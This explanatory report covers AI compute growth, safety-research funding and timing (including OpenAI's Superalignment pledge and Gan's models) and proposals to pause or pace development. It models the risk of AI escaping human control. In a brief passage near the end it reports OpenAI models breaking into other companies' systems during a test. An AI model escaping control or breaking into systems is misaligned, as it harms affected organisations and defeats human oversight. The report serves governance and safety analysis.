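Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, for everyone. The leading developer also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year. Its effective computation therefore grows 14-fold a year, compared with 3.9-fold for the meek developer. If both start with the same budget, the gap between their losses after t years is proportional to

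3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)

Both terms shrink toward zero, the leader's faster. The gap opens at first because the leader improves more quickly, then closes because the leader has little left to gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at

t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.9) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.6) ≈ 3.3 years

The table works this out for two developers that start with $1,000 each. Removable loss is set to 100 at the start.

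| Years | Leader's budget | Meek model's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 35 | 13 | 22 |
| 10 | $340 million | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

The ratio between the two budgets keeps growing, but the gap in loss peaks at year 3 and then narrows. After that, someone who judged the leader's advantage by its spending would wrongly think the advantage was still growing. The date of the peak is uncertain. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap would peak after roughly a decade.

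Gundlach and colleagues describe the period when large developers are far ahead as a possible "governance window". Rules can then focus on a few companies, and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They suggest that faster investment by a safe organisation might even help by widening the lead. But they warn that small groups can accumulate power during this window. Once it closes, limits on the computation used in training would no longer keep strong capabilities from spreading.

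The paper's assumption that spending would grow 3.6-fold a year has held up well. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though these figures cover more than training.

Some evidence also points to convergence. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the gap between the best open model and the frontier fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over its sample. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth of the computation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored almost as high on the general index less than six months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi's developers may have benefited from better methods or from distillation. Moonshot is also not "meek" in the paper's sense, since a run of that size costs far more than $1,000.

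The assumption that has held up worst is that every model learns to predict the same fixed body of human text. Reasoning models learn partly by attempting problems and being rewarded for correct answers, and the index has risen more than twice as fast since they appeared. Gundlach and colleagues foresaw this and say they are uncertain about such models. If developers keep finding new things to train on, each one gives the leader new room to improve, and the gap can reopen.

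Models with a small gap in loss can also differ widely in what they can do. On 41 tasks that required building attacks on web browser software, the best American models gained full control in 20 on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Gundlach and colleagues expect such exceptions in contests between opponents, where a slight edge can decide who wins. The governance window for security may therefore stay open longer than the paper's curve suggests, or reopen with each new training method.

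### Adoption by people and firms

When a new technology spreads through a population, the total number of users usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. The marketing researcher Frank Bass published the standard model of this in 1969:

new adopters = (p + q × N ÷ M) × (M − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted so far, and M is the number who eventually will. The coefficient p sets how fast people adopt on their own initiative, and q sets how fast they adopt by copying others. The first bracket grows as more people adopt, which is a reinforcing loop. The second shrinks as fewer people are left to adopt, which is a balancing loop that eventually outweighs the reinforcing one.

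Suppose 1,000 firms will eventually adopt AI, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, which are typical of marketing researchers' estimates for consumer products.

| Year | New adopters that year | Total adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 71 |
| 4 | 70 | 195 |
| 6 | 103 | 384 |
| 8 | 115 | 612 |
| 10 | 89 | 808 |
| 12 | 47 | 923 |

New adoption peaks in year 8 and has fallen by more than half by year 12. Total use still rises by half over those four years, though journalists might report the fall in new adoption as the end of the AI boom. The basic model has no outflow, so it leaves out firms that adopt AI and later stop using it.

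The opposite mistake is to extend the steep early part of the curve indefinitely. Before the peak, nobody can tell from the data alone how large M is. Epoch AI found that 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% in August. A curve that levels off at 30% and one that levels off at 100% could both pass through those two points.

These percentages describe each month's new papers, not the share of mathematicians who use AI, and some authors who already used it may only have started to mention it. Only 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged using language models.

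Existing users can also use AI more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) was recently doubling about every month, measured by its value at public prices. Nearly all of these researchers had presumably adopted AI already, so a count of adopters would have missed most of that growth.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and getting people to change how they work, and they expect the last step to determine how fast the transformation happens. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and working methods around them. In medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution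 slow adoption further.

Critics such as Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply that individuals often start using AI without waiting for their institutions. The mathematics figures fit this reply, since mathematicians can try a chatbot without anyone's permission, but the figures are weak evidence about adoption in hospitals or power companies. Another objection is that AI developers can automate their own research first, so capabilities could advance very quickly while the rest of the economy has barely changed.

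Slow adoption probably gives society more time to prepare for job losses, but it can leave less time to prepare for misuse. An attacker needs only one working copy of a model, while protection depends on thousands of organisations installing updates and changing their habits. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly institutions change, hospitals and power companies will also be slow to adopt defences, so they will have to start well before the lag begins.

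## Safety research that takes time to pay off

Safety research has to begin well before anyone needs the results. Annual spending on it is a flow that builds up the stocks that provide protection: safety knowledge, trained researchers, and working institutions such as testing teams and regulators. Someone who expects these stocks to rise and fall with each year's budget will see little harm in waiting. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suspect that the same reasoning underlies "wait and see" views on climate change.

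### What a late surge of money can buy

Suppose new safety researchers need two years of training before they produce anything useful. One program hires 20 people a year for five years. Another hires nobody until year 5, then hires 200 people at once. By the end of year 6, both have paid for 400 person-years of work. The table shows research in person-years of work by trained staff.

| Year | Steady program: trained staff | Research done so far | Late surge: trained staff | Research done so far |
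|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 80 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| 8 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 400 |

At the end of year 6 the surge has produced nothing, and doubling it would only have doubled the number of trainees. The surge catches up two years later and then pulls ahead because it has twice the staff, so whether it came too late depends on when the danger arrives.

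Money can shorten the delay by attracting people who already have most of the skills. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) to switch fields. Hiring from another safety group is even quicker, but it doesn't increase the total number of safety researchers.

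The team's short history gives some idea of the lead times. Five months after it started, it published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But it had started with OpenAI's existing alignment researchers, so experienced people needed five months for one early result. A doctorate takes about five years. Institutions can also be slow, and the task force behind the SL5 security standard expects to need three or four years. There is little hard evidence on how long an engineer takes to become a good safety researcher, so the two years in the example are a guess.

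### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI also promised the new effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" make this a fixed amount, a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. That amount becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the total grows.

The table assumes that the total grows 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales of computing power have, and shows two readings of the pledge. In the first, safety research uses the full fifth throughout the four years. In the second, the fifth is a total spread evenly over the four years, at 5% a year.

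| Time since the pledge | Full fifth throughout | Spread over four years |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 5% |
| 1 year | 8% | 2% |
| 2 years | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 years | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 years | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while spending 0.5% of its compute on the problem after four years. The real share would probably have been smaller, since OpenAI's computing power more than tripled in 2025 alone.

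Many people took the pledge to mean a lasting share. The South China Morning Post reported it as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future purchases. In 2024 a group of senators asked whether the company would dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then used similar words in an August 2024 post, quoted by NDTV, that described a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the whole company. With 2.5-fold growth, a fifth of OpenAI's total at that point would have been 2.7 times the original amount.

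The 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligent systems, and OpenAI had said this came on top of its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Altman's version was broader because it covered all safety efforts, but weaker because it could count that existing work.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a *Fortune* investigation based on half a dozen anonymous sources, reported that the Superalignment team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI divided up its compute every quarter, so the team had to win its share each time, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

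This vagueness makes it hard to say how badly OpenAI broke its promise. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, the team got 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. By May 2024, with 2.5-fold growth, the full 20% would have been about 9% of the company's total compute, and an even share for each year about 2%. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, the team would even have been on schedule, so a promise of this kind is almost impossible to check until its last year.

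The team did not last that long. In May 2024 both its leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. OpenAI said it had integrated the researchers into its wider research arm. *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (Holmes) discusses this change. Saunders (2024), a former member, told the US Senate that many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources. Another former member, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose account appears in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, said the pledge had been important in recruiting them. So the shortage of compute also led OpenAI to lose trained people, a stock that can shrink much faster than it grows.

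A clearer pledge would specify a percentage of current compute and define what counts as safety research. Even then, it would be hard to audit. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but it based the figure on best-effort labels for a single week.

### Gan's model of a lab's compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a mathematical model to try to work out how much it would help to use more compute for safety, and when a lab should use it. The model follows one AI lab from the point where AI can fully automate software engineering to the point where it beats top human experts at virtually every mental task, which takes 18 months at full speed. Catastrophe in the model means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

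The lab divides its compute K among three uses. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research (making models more powerful), 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)

where x is the share of compute spent on capability research. Because of the square root, halving x reduces the speed by only 29%. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold along the way, since better models help build their successors.

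Safety knowledge S is a stock that starts at zero. If s is the share of compute spent on safety research, the stock grows by

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%))

When safety research gets its usual 5% share of compute, half of the lab's learning comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as watching models it has already released. The other half depends on safety compute, with diminishing returns, so doubling that compute speeds up learning overall by only about a fifth.

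Knowledge then reduces risk:

risk per month = (h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the risk from each month a model of a given capability is in use, since every month gives it new chances to escape control. k(F) is the risk from each step of progress, since nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. If the lab moves at half speed, it spends twice as long at each capability level, so the total monthly risk it accumulates there doubles. The risk from steps stays the same because the lab still takes every step. Knowledge reduces both risks by the same percentage. Halving them requires adding 0.69 to S, which takes eight months at the usual 5% share.

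Adding up the monthly risks gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The numbers come mostly from a worked example by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project and from Gan's own assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk after a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | AI Futures Project's figure for a different policy, reinterpreted by Gan |
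| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative, similar to Anthropic's recent spending |
| Division of compute at full speed | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed |
| Timing of the risk | Three-quarters in the upper half of the capability range | Assumed |

The second row matters most, because Gan uses it to set the productivity of safety research at 0.086. The AI Futures Project's 40% was for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan treats this system as equivalent to a year's pause during which safety research continues, and acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive.

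### The effect of spending early

Gan then asks how far extra safety research could reduce the risk if the lab took the compute from customers. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. Capability research keeps its 50%, so progress is no slower.

| Safety research's share of compute | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if it starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
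| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| More than a third at first, falling in stages to 5% | 51% | 14% |

Customers give up the same amount under the plans in the last two rows. A simpler plan, with a single drop from 26% to 5%, brings the risk to 52%. "Early" here can mean well into the 18 months, because capability rises slowly at first. The simpler plan drops to 5% after about 12 months, and the plan in the last row reaches 5% after about 15.

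One reason to spend early is that knowledge reduces all later risk. In this scenario, though, most of the risk falls in the last three months. After a year at full speed, 88% of it still lies ahead, so knowledge gained on the first day reduces only slightly more risk than knowledge gained a year later.

The loss to customers makes a bigger difference. At the start, the lab has far less compute and its models are less useful, so customers lose little when safety research takes a large share of the compute. After 12 months, the same share is worth almost three times as much to them.

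The advantage from growing compute depends on a questionable assumption. In the model, learning depends on the share of compute that safety research gets rather than the amount. The lab learns as much from spending a tenth of its compute on safety research in month 1 as in month 18, when a tenth is eight times as large. If learning rose with the amount instead, later safety research would achieve more. Gan shows that the advantage disappears in one such version of the model.

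### Taking compute from capability research

The lab could also take the extra compute from capability research. Taking a given share from there reduces risk by 25% more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. That benefit outweighs the longer exposure to existing models as long as safety research is at least about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

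But slowing capability research also hurts customers. They get better models later, and they wait longer for the compute that the lab will free up when it finishes that research. Which source of compute does less harm therefore depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, taking compute from them now does less harm. If their share will stay at 45%, slowing capability research does less. The two do equal harm at a share of about 64%.

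With the 11.5% limit on customers' losses, it hardly matters where the compute comes from. Even when slowing capability research causes smaller losses, the best plan that includes it lowers the risk from 51% to 50%. With a limit six times as large, taking compute only from customers lowers the risk to 30%, while also slowing capability research lowers it to between 15% and 21%. Customers have little compute left by then, so each further cut hurts them more.

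Slowing capability research also sacrifices less if it already uses more than about 64% of the lab's compute. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that, on those accounts, extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

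### How much the results depend on the inputs

The fall from 75% to 51% comes from putting one group's judgments into a set of equations, so it should not be read as a forecast. Surveys of AI researchers give a median risk of only 5–10%. A lower starting risk changes the size of the benefit but not the best timing.

The productivity of safety research has a much larger effect, and nobody has measured it. In the next table, the danger of each model stays the same and only the amount the lab learns per month changes.

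| Productivity of safety research | Risk with 5% of compute on safety | Risk with 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the main case | 98% | 97% |
| Half | 94% | 88% |
| Main case | 75% | 58% |
| One and a half times | 51% | 31% |

If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, nearly tripling its compute achieves almost nothing. Another assumption is that the danger ends once the lab reaches its goal. If the final AI model stays as dangerous to run as before, and only further safety research reduces the risk, the probability of catastrophe is 99% or higher with either share of compute for safety.

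A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), uses the same equations to quantify the late surge. The lab in that paper must keep its monthly risk below a ceiling, which its final model would exceed 57-fold without any safety knowledge. Even if the lab switched all its compute to safety research, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast as usual and need at least 17 months to gain enough knowledge. These figures assume the main value for productivity. At half that value, the lab would need almost three years.

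### Reasons to wait

Spending later has advantages that the main version of Gan's model leaves out. Researchers can study systems that exist instead of guessing what they will be like. Early results may also become obsolete. OpenAI said in 2023 that its alignment methods relied on people's ability to judge what a model does, and so would not work on systems much smarter than people. If so, some of the research on those methods will be of little use later.

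Stronger AI could do some of the research too. OpenAI's plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and then run it on vast amounts of compute. If that works, a year of safety research late in the process could achieve more than many years of it would now. But OpenAI would first have to find a way to train such a researcher, confirm that it was trustworthy and test the whole process for failures.

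Early decisions can also be hard to reverse. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of the Internet, which was not designed with security in mind from the start. It remains less secure than it could have been, which still harms its users. The paper also argues that research done today can make safety features cheaper, so future developers are more likely to include them.

The risk that safety research will become obsolete is a stronger reason against funding particular results than against training people. A researcher whose specialty stops mattering can move to a new problem, usually faster than a newcomer could learn the field. Testing teams can also keep their staff, equipment and access to companies when they have to replace their tests.

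### How loss of knowledge changes the timing

Safety knowledge that becomes obsolete has a depreciation rate, equivalent to the retirement rate for chips. How that rate affects the timing of safety research depends on whether the danger comes all at once or over many years.

Suppose a project takes two years, and its results then lose 20% of their value each year. The table first shows how much of that value is left if a single dangerous event happens ten years from now. The last two columns are for danger spread evenly over the ten years, and show the results' value as an equivalent number of years of full protection.

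| Project starts | Single event, no loss | Single event, 20% loss | Spread out, no loss | Spread out, 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 17% | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| In 4 years | 100% | 41% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| In 8 years | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| In 9 years | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the danger is a single event, depreciation makes it best to start as late as possible, but a project that starts a year later than that is worthless. Someone unsure of the event's date therefore has good reason to start earlier than the best start date in the table. If the danger is spread over time, starting now is still best, although depreciation reduces its advantage over waiting four years from 100% to about 40%.

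Rising productivity can reverse that result. If researchers become 20% more productive each year, a project that starts in four years achieves about twice as much. With the 20% loss, it provides the equivalent of 6.1 years of protection, compared with 4.2 for one that starts now.

Gan's companion paper finds a similar pattern. It subtracts a loss from the knowledge gained each month:

knowledge lost per month = d × speed of progress × S

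Knowledge therefore becomes obsolete as models change, not simply as time passes. With d = 0.69, the lab's initial knowledge loses half its effect by the end. Gan then looks for the best time to pause capability research for 12 months and move its compute to safety research. Without the pause, the risk is 75% in every row.

| Safety research on the strongest models | Knowledge kept to the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
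|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| No more productive | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting a long time before pausing helps only when early knowledge fades and later research is more productive. Even then, choosing the best month to pause lowers the risk by only three percentage points, while pausing at all lowers it by 45 or more. Fading knowledge does more harm than bad timing because it doubles the risk that remains after the pause.

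Waiting too long is worse than starting too soon. In the version without depreciation, an extra month for safety research no longer reduces risk after about month 16 of the 18. By then the lab's current model is so dangerous that running it for another month adds more risk than the new knowledge removes.

### Models that reach other conclusions

Some economists have found that safety spending should rise over time. In growth models by Charles Jones and by Aschenbrenner, the former Superalignment researcher, a society puts more of its effort into safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. In Gan's model, service to customers counts the same whenever it is provided, so this reason to spend later doesn't apply. The growth models also cover whole economies over long periods, while Gan's covers 18 months in which compute grows eightfold.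 A government could follow both by spending more on safety as the country gets richer and concentrating that spending early in any period of rapid AI progress.

Another objection is that developers decide for themselves how to use their compute, whereas Gan assumes that the lab follows a regulator's instructions. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models competing developers that each choose how much to spend on safety and on performance. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute increases safety only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that raising both budgets by the same proportion would increase safety by more. If doubling both budgets tripled performance but only doubled safety, cheaper compute would make the developers' systems less safe.

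## Pausing AI training while chips keep accumulating

A pause in AI development would give safety researchers more time, but it would also give companies time to collect more chips. A compute overhang is computing power that has built up without being used for training and that developers could quickly apply once a limit ends. If companies' computing power doubled every six months, they would end a two-year ban on large training runs with 16 times as much as they had at the start.

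### The overhang argument

People who worry about overhang think a pause would delay AI by much less than its own length:

1. A pause stops large training runs.
2. Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms.
3. The pause ends suddenly.
4. Developers can then quickly turn the accumulated chips and algorithms to training.
5. Therefore, progress jumps and makes up for much of the lost time.

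AI Futures Project wants to slow AI down, but its *How to pace the US frontier* warns that unused compute could pile up like "dry tinder" under an international agreement and lead to very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Gan notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also lists overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI investment depends on momentum and that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period of low funding and slow progress. Opponents of a pause can use either this prediction or the prediction that chips will keep accumulating, but the two conflict, because few chips would accumulate if investors left.

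The argument assumes that the pause ends suddenly, which is easy to overlook. A government that raised its limit on training in steps would make developers spread their use of the accumulated chips over several years. It would have much less control if the pause ended because an agreement with a rival collapsed.

### Chip orders during a pause

If AI training paused, companies could not immediately stop buying chips. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic says it gets most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the hardware. Companies could also keep earning money from their existing models. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes would require them to use all their compute to serve outside customers.

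But customers might not need any new chips for a while. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of its compute spending. Giving them all of its compute would multiply their supply by 2.6 to 3.7. Even if their demand doubled every six months, that would meet it for about 8 to 11 months without new chips. The real period would be shorter, because some of the other compute already serves free users.

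A pause in AI training would probably reduce new chip orders, though not to zero. The world's total computing power could still grow, since even constant sales would raise it by about 80% in a year.

### Moving chips from customers to training

In a filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, model development or customers. It also warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated hardware that doesn't suit them well. Some chips, such as the H20, are better for running models than for training them. But this difference matters less for reasoning models, because part of their training consists of running them on practice problems.

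A developer would also lose revenue by taking chips back from customers. After a long pause, many businesses would rely on the extra service, so the developer might reclaim only some of the chips. It would have a reason to reclaim more if rivals were already training bigger models.

A regulator could make it physically harder to switch chips from running models to training them. The AI Futures Project recommends preparing for "inference-only retrofitting", which would adapt hardware so that it could run finished models but not train new ones. Without that preparation, the group says, countries that wanted to pause quickly might have to shut down most of their chips.

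### How much of the delay remains

Gan's allocation model, described in the previous section, shows how much growing compute shortens a delay. In the model, a lab needs 18 months to reach its goal at full speed while its compute doubles every six months.

Suppose the lab halves the share of compute it spends on capability research. Speed in the model depends on the square root of research compute, so the lab works at 1/√2, or 71%, of its usual speed. If its compute never grew, it would need √2 times as long:

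18 × √2 = 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months

With growing compute, the delay is only 4.1 months. In both cases the lab has done 71% of the necessary research by month 18, when it would otherwise have finished. Without growth, it does the remaining 29% at its original slow pace. With growth, its compute is eight times as large by then, so it works √8, or 2.8, times as fast as it did at the start. The exact finishing date is

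12 × log₂(1 + (2^1.5 − 1) × √2) = 22.1 months

The 12 appears because research speed doubles every 12 months when compute doubles every six. Better models also speed up research, but equally at each capability level in both cases, so this effect cancels out.

A full pause loses even more of its delay. The next table applies the same equations to a lab that stops capability research for 12 months and then resumes with its usual share of compute.

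| Month a milestone would have arrived | Month it arrives after the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 12 months |
| 6 | 15.3 | 9.3 months |
| 12 | 19.0 | 7.0 months |
| 18 | 23.2 | 5.2 months |

The lab's compute quadruples during the pause, so it resumes at twice its old speed. It never fully catches up to where it would have been without the pause, but by the end it has made up more than half of the lost year. If the 12-month pause started in month 12 instead, it would delay the end by 9.3 months, because the lab would have less time left to catch up.

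Real developers could do better or worse than those in the model, who move gradually through every capability level. A company with four times as much compute might immediately try a training run four times as large, but it would not have learned from the runs in between, which normally reveal problems while they are still fairly cheap to fix.

In the model, all capability research also stops during the pause. A ban on large training runs alone would do much less, because researchers could keep testing algorithms on smaller models. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that delaying one pretraining run (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low, but even so, more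 than 90% of the six-week delay would disappear.

### Limiting chips as well as training

How much of the delay from a pause lasts depends heavily on chip purchases. The table applies Gan's equations to a 12-month pause at the start under four assumptions. No chips wear out in any row, and in all but the last, compute goes back to doubling every six months after the pause.

| The lab's chip purchases | Compute after the pause, compared with before | Delay at the end |
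|---|---|---|
| Keep growing | 4 times | 5.2 months |
| Stay at their old rate during the pause | 2.4 times | 7.5 months |
| Stop during the pause | The same | 12 months |
| Stop during the pause, then compute grows half as fast | The same | 16.5 months |

If the lab buys no chips during the pause, no hardware overhang builds up and the whole delay remains. If investors also lose confidence, as wolajacy expects, AI is delayed by longer than the pause itself. If the lab keeps buying chips at a constant rate, less than two-thirds of the delay remains, because its stock of chips still more than doubles.

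Governments could restrict chip supply directly, and the AI Futures Project lists this among its options. Such a limit would have to start early, because chips already on order would still arrive. It would also deprive customers of compute that does not add to the danger, and it would not stop algorithms from improving.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Accumulated compute can also help make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan's model has the same three stocks as the allocation model: compute, capability and safety knowledge.

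The regulator makes two promises:

- **A risk ceiling.** The monthly risk of catastrophe never exceeds a fixed level, about 5% for the whole industry or 1.6% for each of three companies.
- **A development deadline.** No capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

The deadline reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. It applies at every capability level because a rival could overtake at any of them. The 12-month pause described earlier therefore uses all the time allowed, although it delays the end by only 5.2 months.

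At the assumed productivity, the lab needs at least 17.2 months of all-out safety research to meet the ceiling. The deadline allows 30 months in total (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If safety research is less than 57% (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

That calculation leaves no compute for building the final model. To find a policy that could work, Gan has the lab delay development by 12 months and use all its compute for safety research in the meantime. After the delay, the lab has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, reaching every capability exactly 12 months late. The other seven-eighths goes to safety research.

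A lab that used half its compute for capability research after the pause would catch up. This lab instead keeps to the old pace, so what would have been an overhang becomes extra protection. Both of the policy's promises hold if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it promise both? | Services customers lose over five years |
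|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the main assumption | No | |
| 57–69% | Unknown | |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

The 13% is low only because services grow so quickly that most of their five-year value comes near the end. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. It is hard to see how a company with no customers could keep doubling its compute every six months, as the policy requires. The version in the last row is more realistic. It stops customer services for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39% of compute.

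The policy also depends on early safety knowledge staying useful. If half of it became obsolete by the end, even the productivity in the main case would be too low to keep both promises. Waiting until there are better models to study can then help, but a lab running at full speed exceeds the ceiling in month 13, and a later pause cannot undo that.

If the risk ceiling is loosened to 0.15 a month on Gan's scale and later research is three times as productive, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet both requirements. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge, and later ones begin after the risk has passed the ceiling.

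Even a ceiling that the lab respects every month guarantees little safety by itself, because a lab that stayed just below it for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe. The simulated risks are much lower because the lab is well below the ceiling most of the time.

### What the 2026 proposals limit

In 2026, several prominent people in the industry called for slower development. After OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during a test, Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development.

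This became known as "pacing", but Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody agrees on what the word means. The proposals differ in whether they limit a stock, a flow, a share or a delay.

| Proposal | What it limits | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chip supply | New chips | Flow |
| Ban large training runs | New frontier models | Flow |
| Cap risk at 1% per company per month | Risk taken each month | Flow |
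| Reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety | Use of compute | Share |
| Cap capability research at 15% of compute | Use of compute | Share |
| Forbid models that predict text better than an agreed level | Capability reached | Stock |
| Bar models less than nine months old from AI research | Time before a model can help build others | Delay |

Only restrictions on chip supply directly prevent an overhang. Other restrictions let companies keep accumulating chips, though some would give them less reason to.

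*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research before the cap, so the cap would cut its research compute to less than a quarter of the original amount. If the company's total compute kept doubling every six months, its research compute would return to the original amount in just over a year. It would still be far below what it would have been without the cap.

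In Gan's model, limiting AI training to a fixed share of compute makes the delay predictable, but the risk still depends on how well safety research goes. With a risk ceiling, the risk is predictable and the length of the delay depends on safety research. A ceiling that causes a 12-month delay in the main case would cause a 25-month delay if safety research were half as productive.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the limit on text prediction. Developers would agree not to cross certain levels until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider this helpful but weaker than other options, partly because companies could game the measure. Pachocki acknowledges that it would also miss progress made after pretraining. Companies could keep improving their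 algorithms and buying chips while staying below the limit, so they might move well past it soon after it ended.

Waiting periods slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer than the waiting period because the rule applies again to each new model. Under the same assumptions, a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The 14-day wait would therefore have a far larger effect than the single six-week delay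 to pretraining.

In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that caps on research compute are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Caps slow progress immediately, while waiting periods have more effect in the long run, so the two authors favour using both if politics allows.

Almost all of these rules require someone to check how companies use their compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that even rules that do not mention compute need this check, because a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. As chips accumulate, the same hidden fraction of them could do more of this work.

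### Whether a pause is worth it

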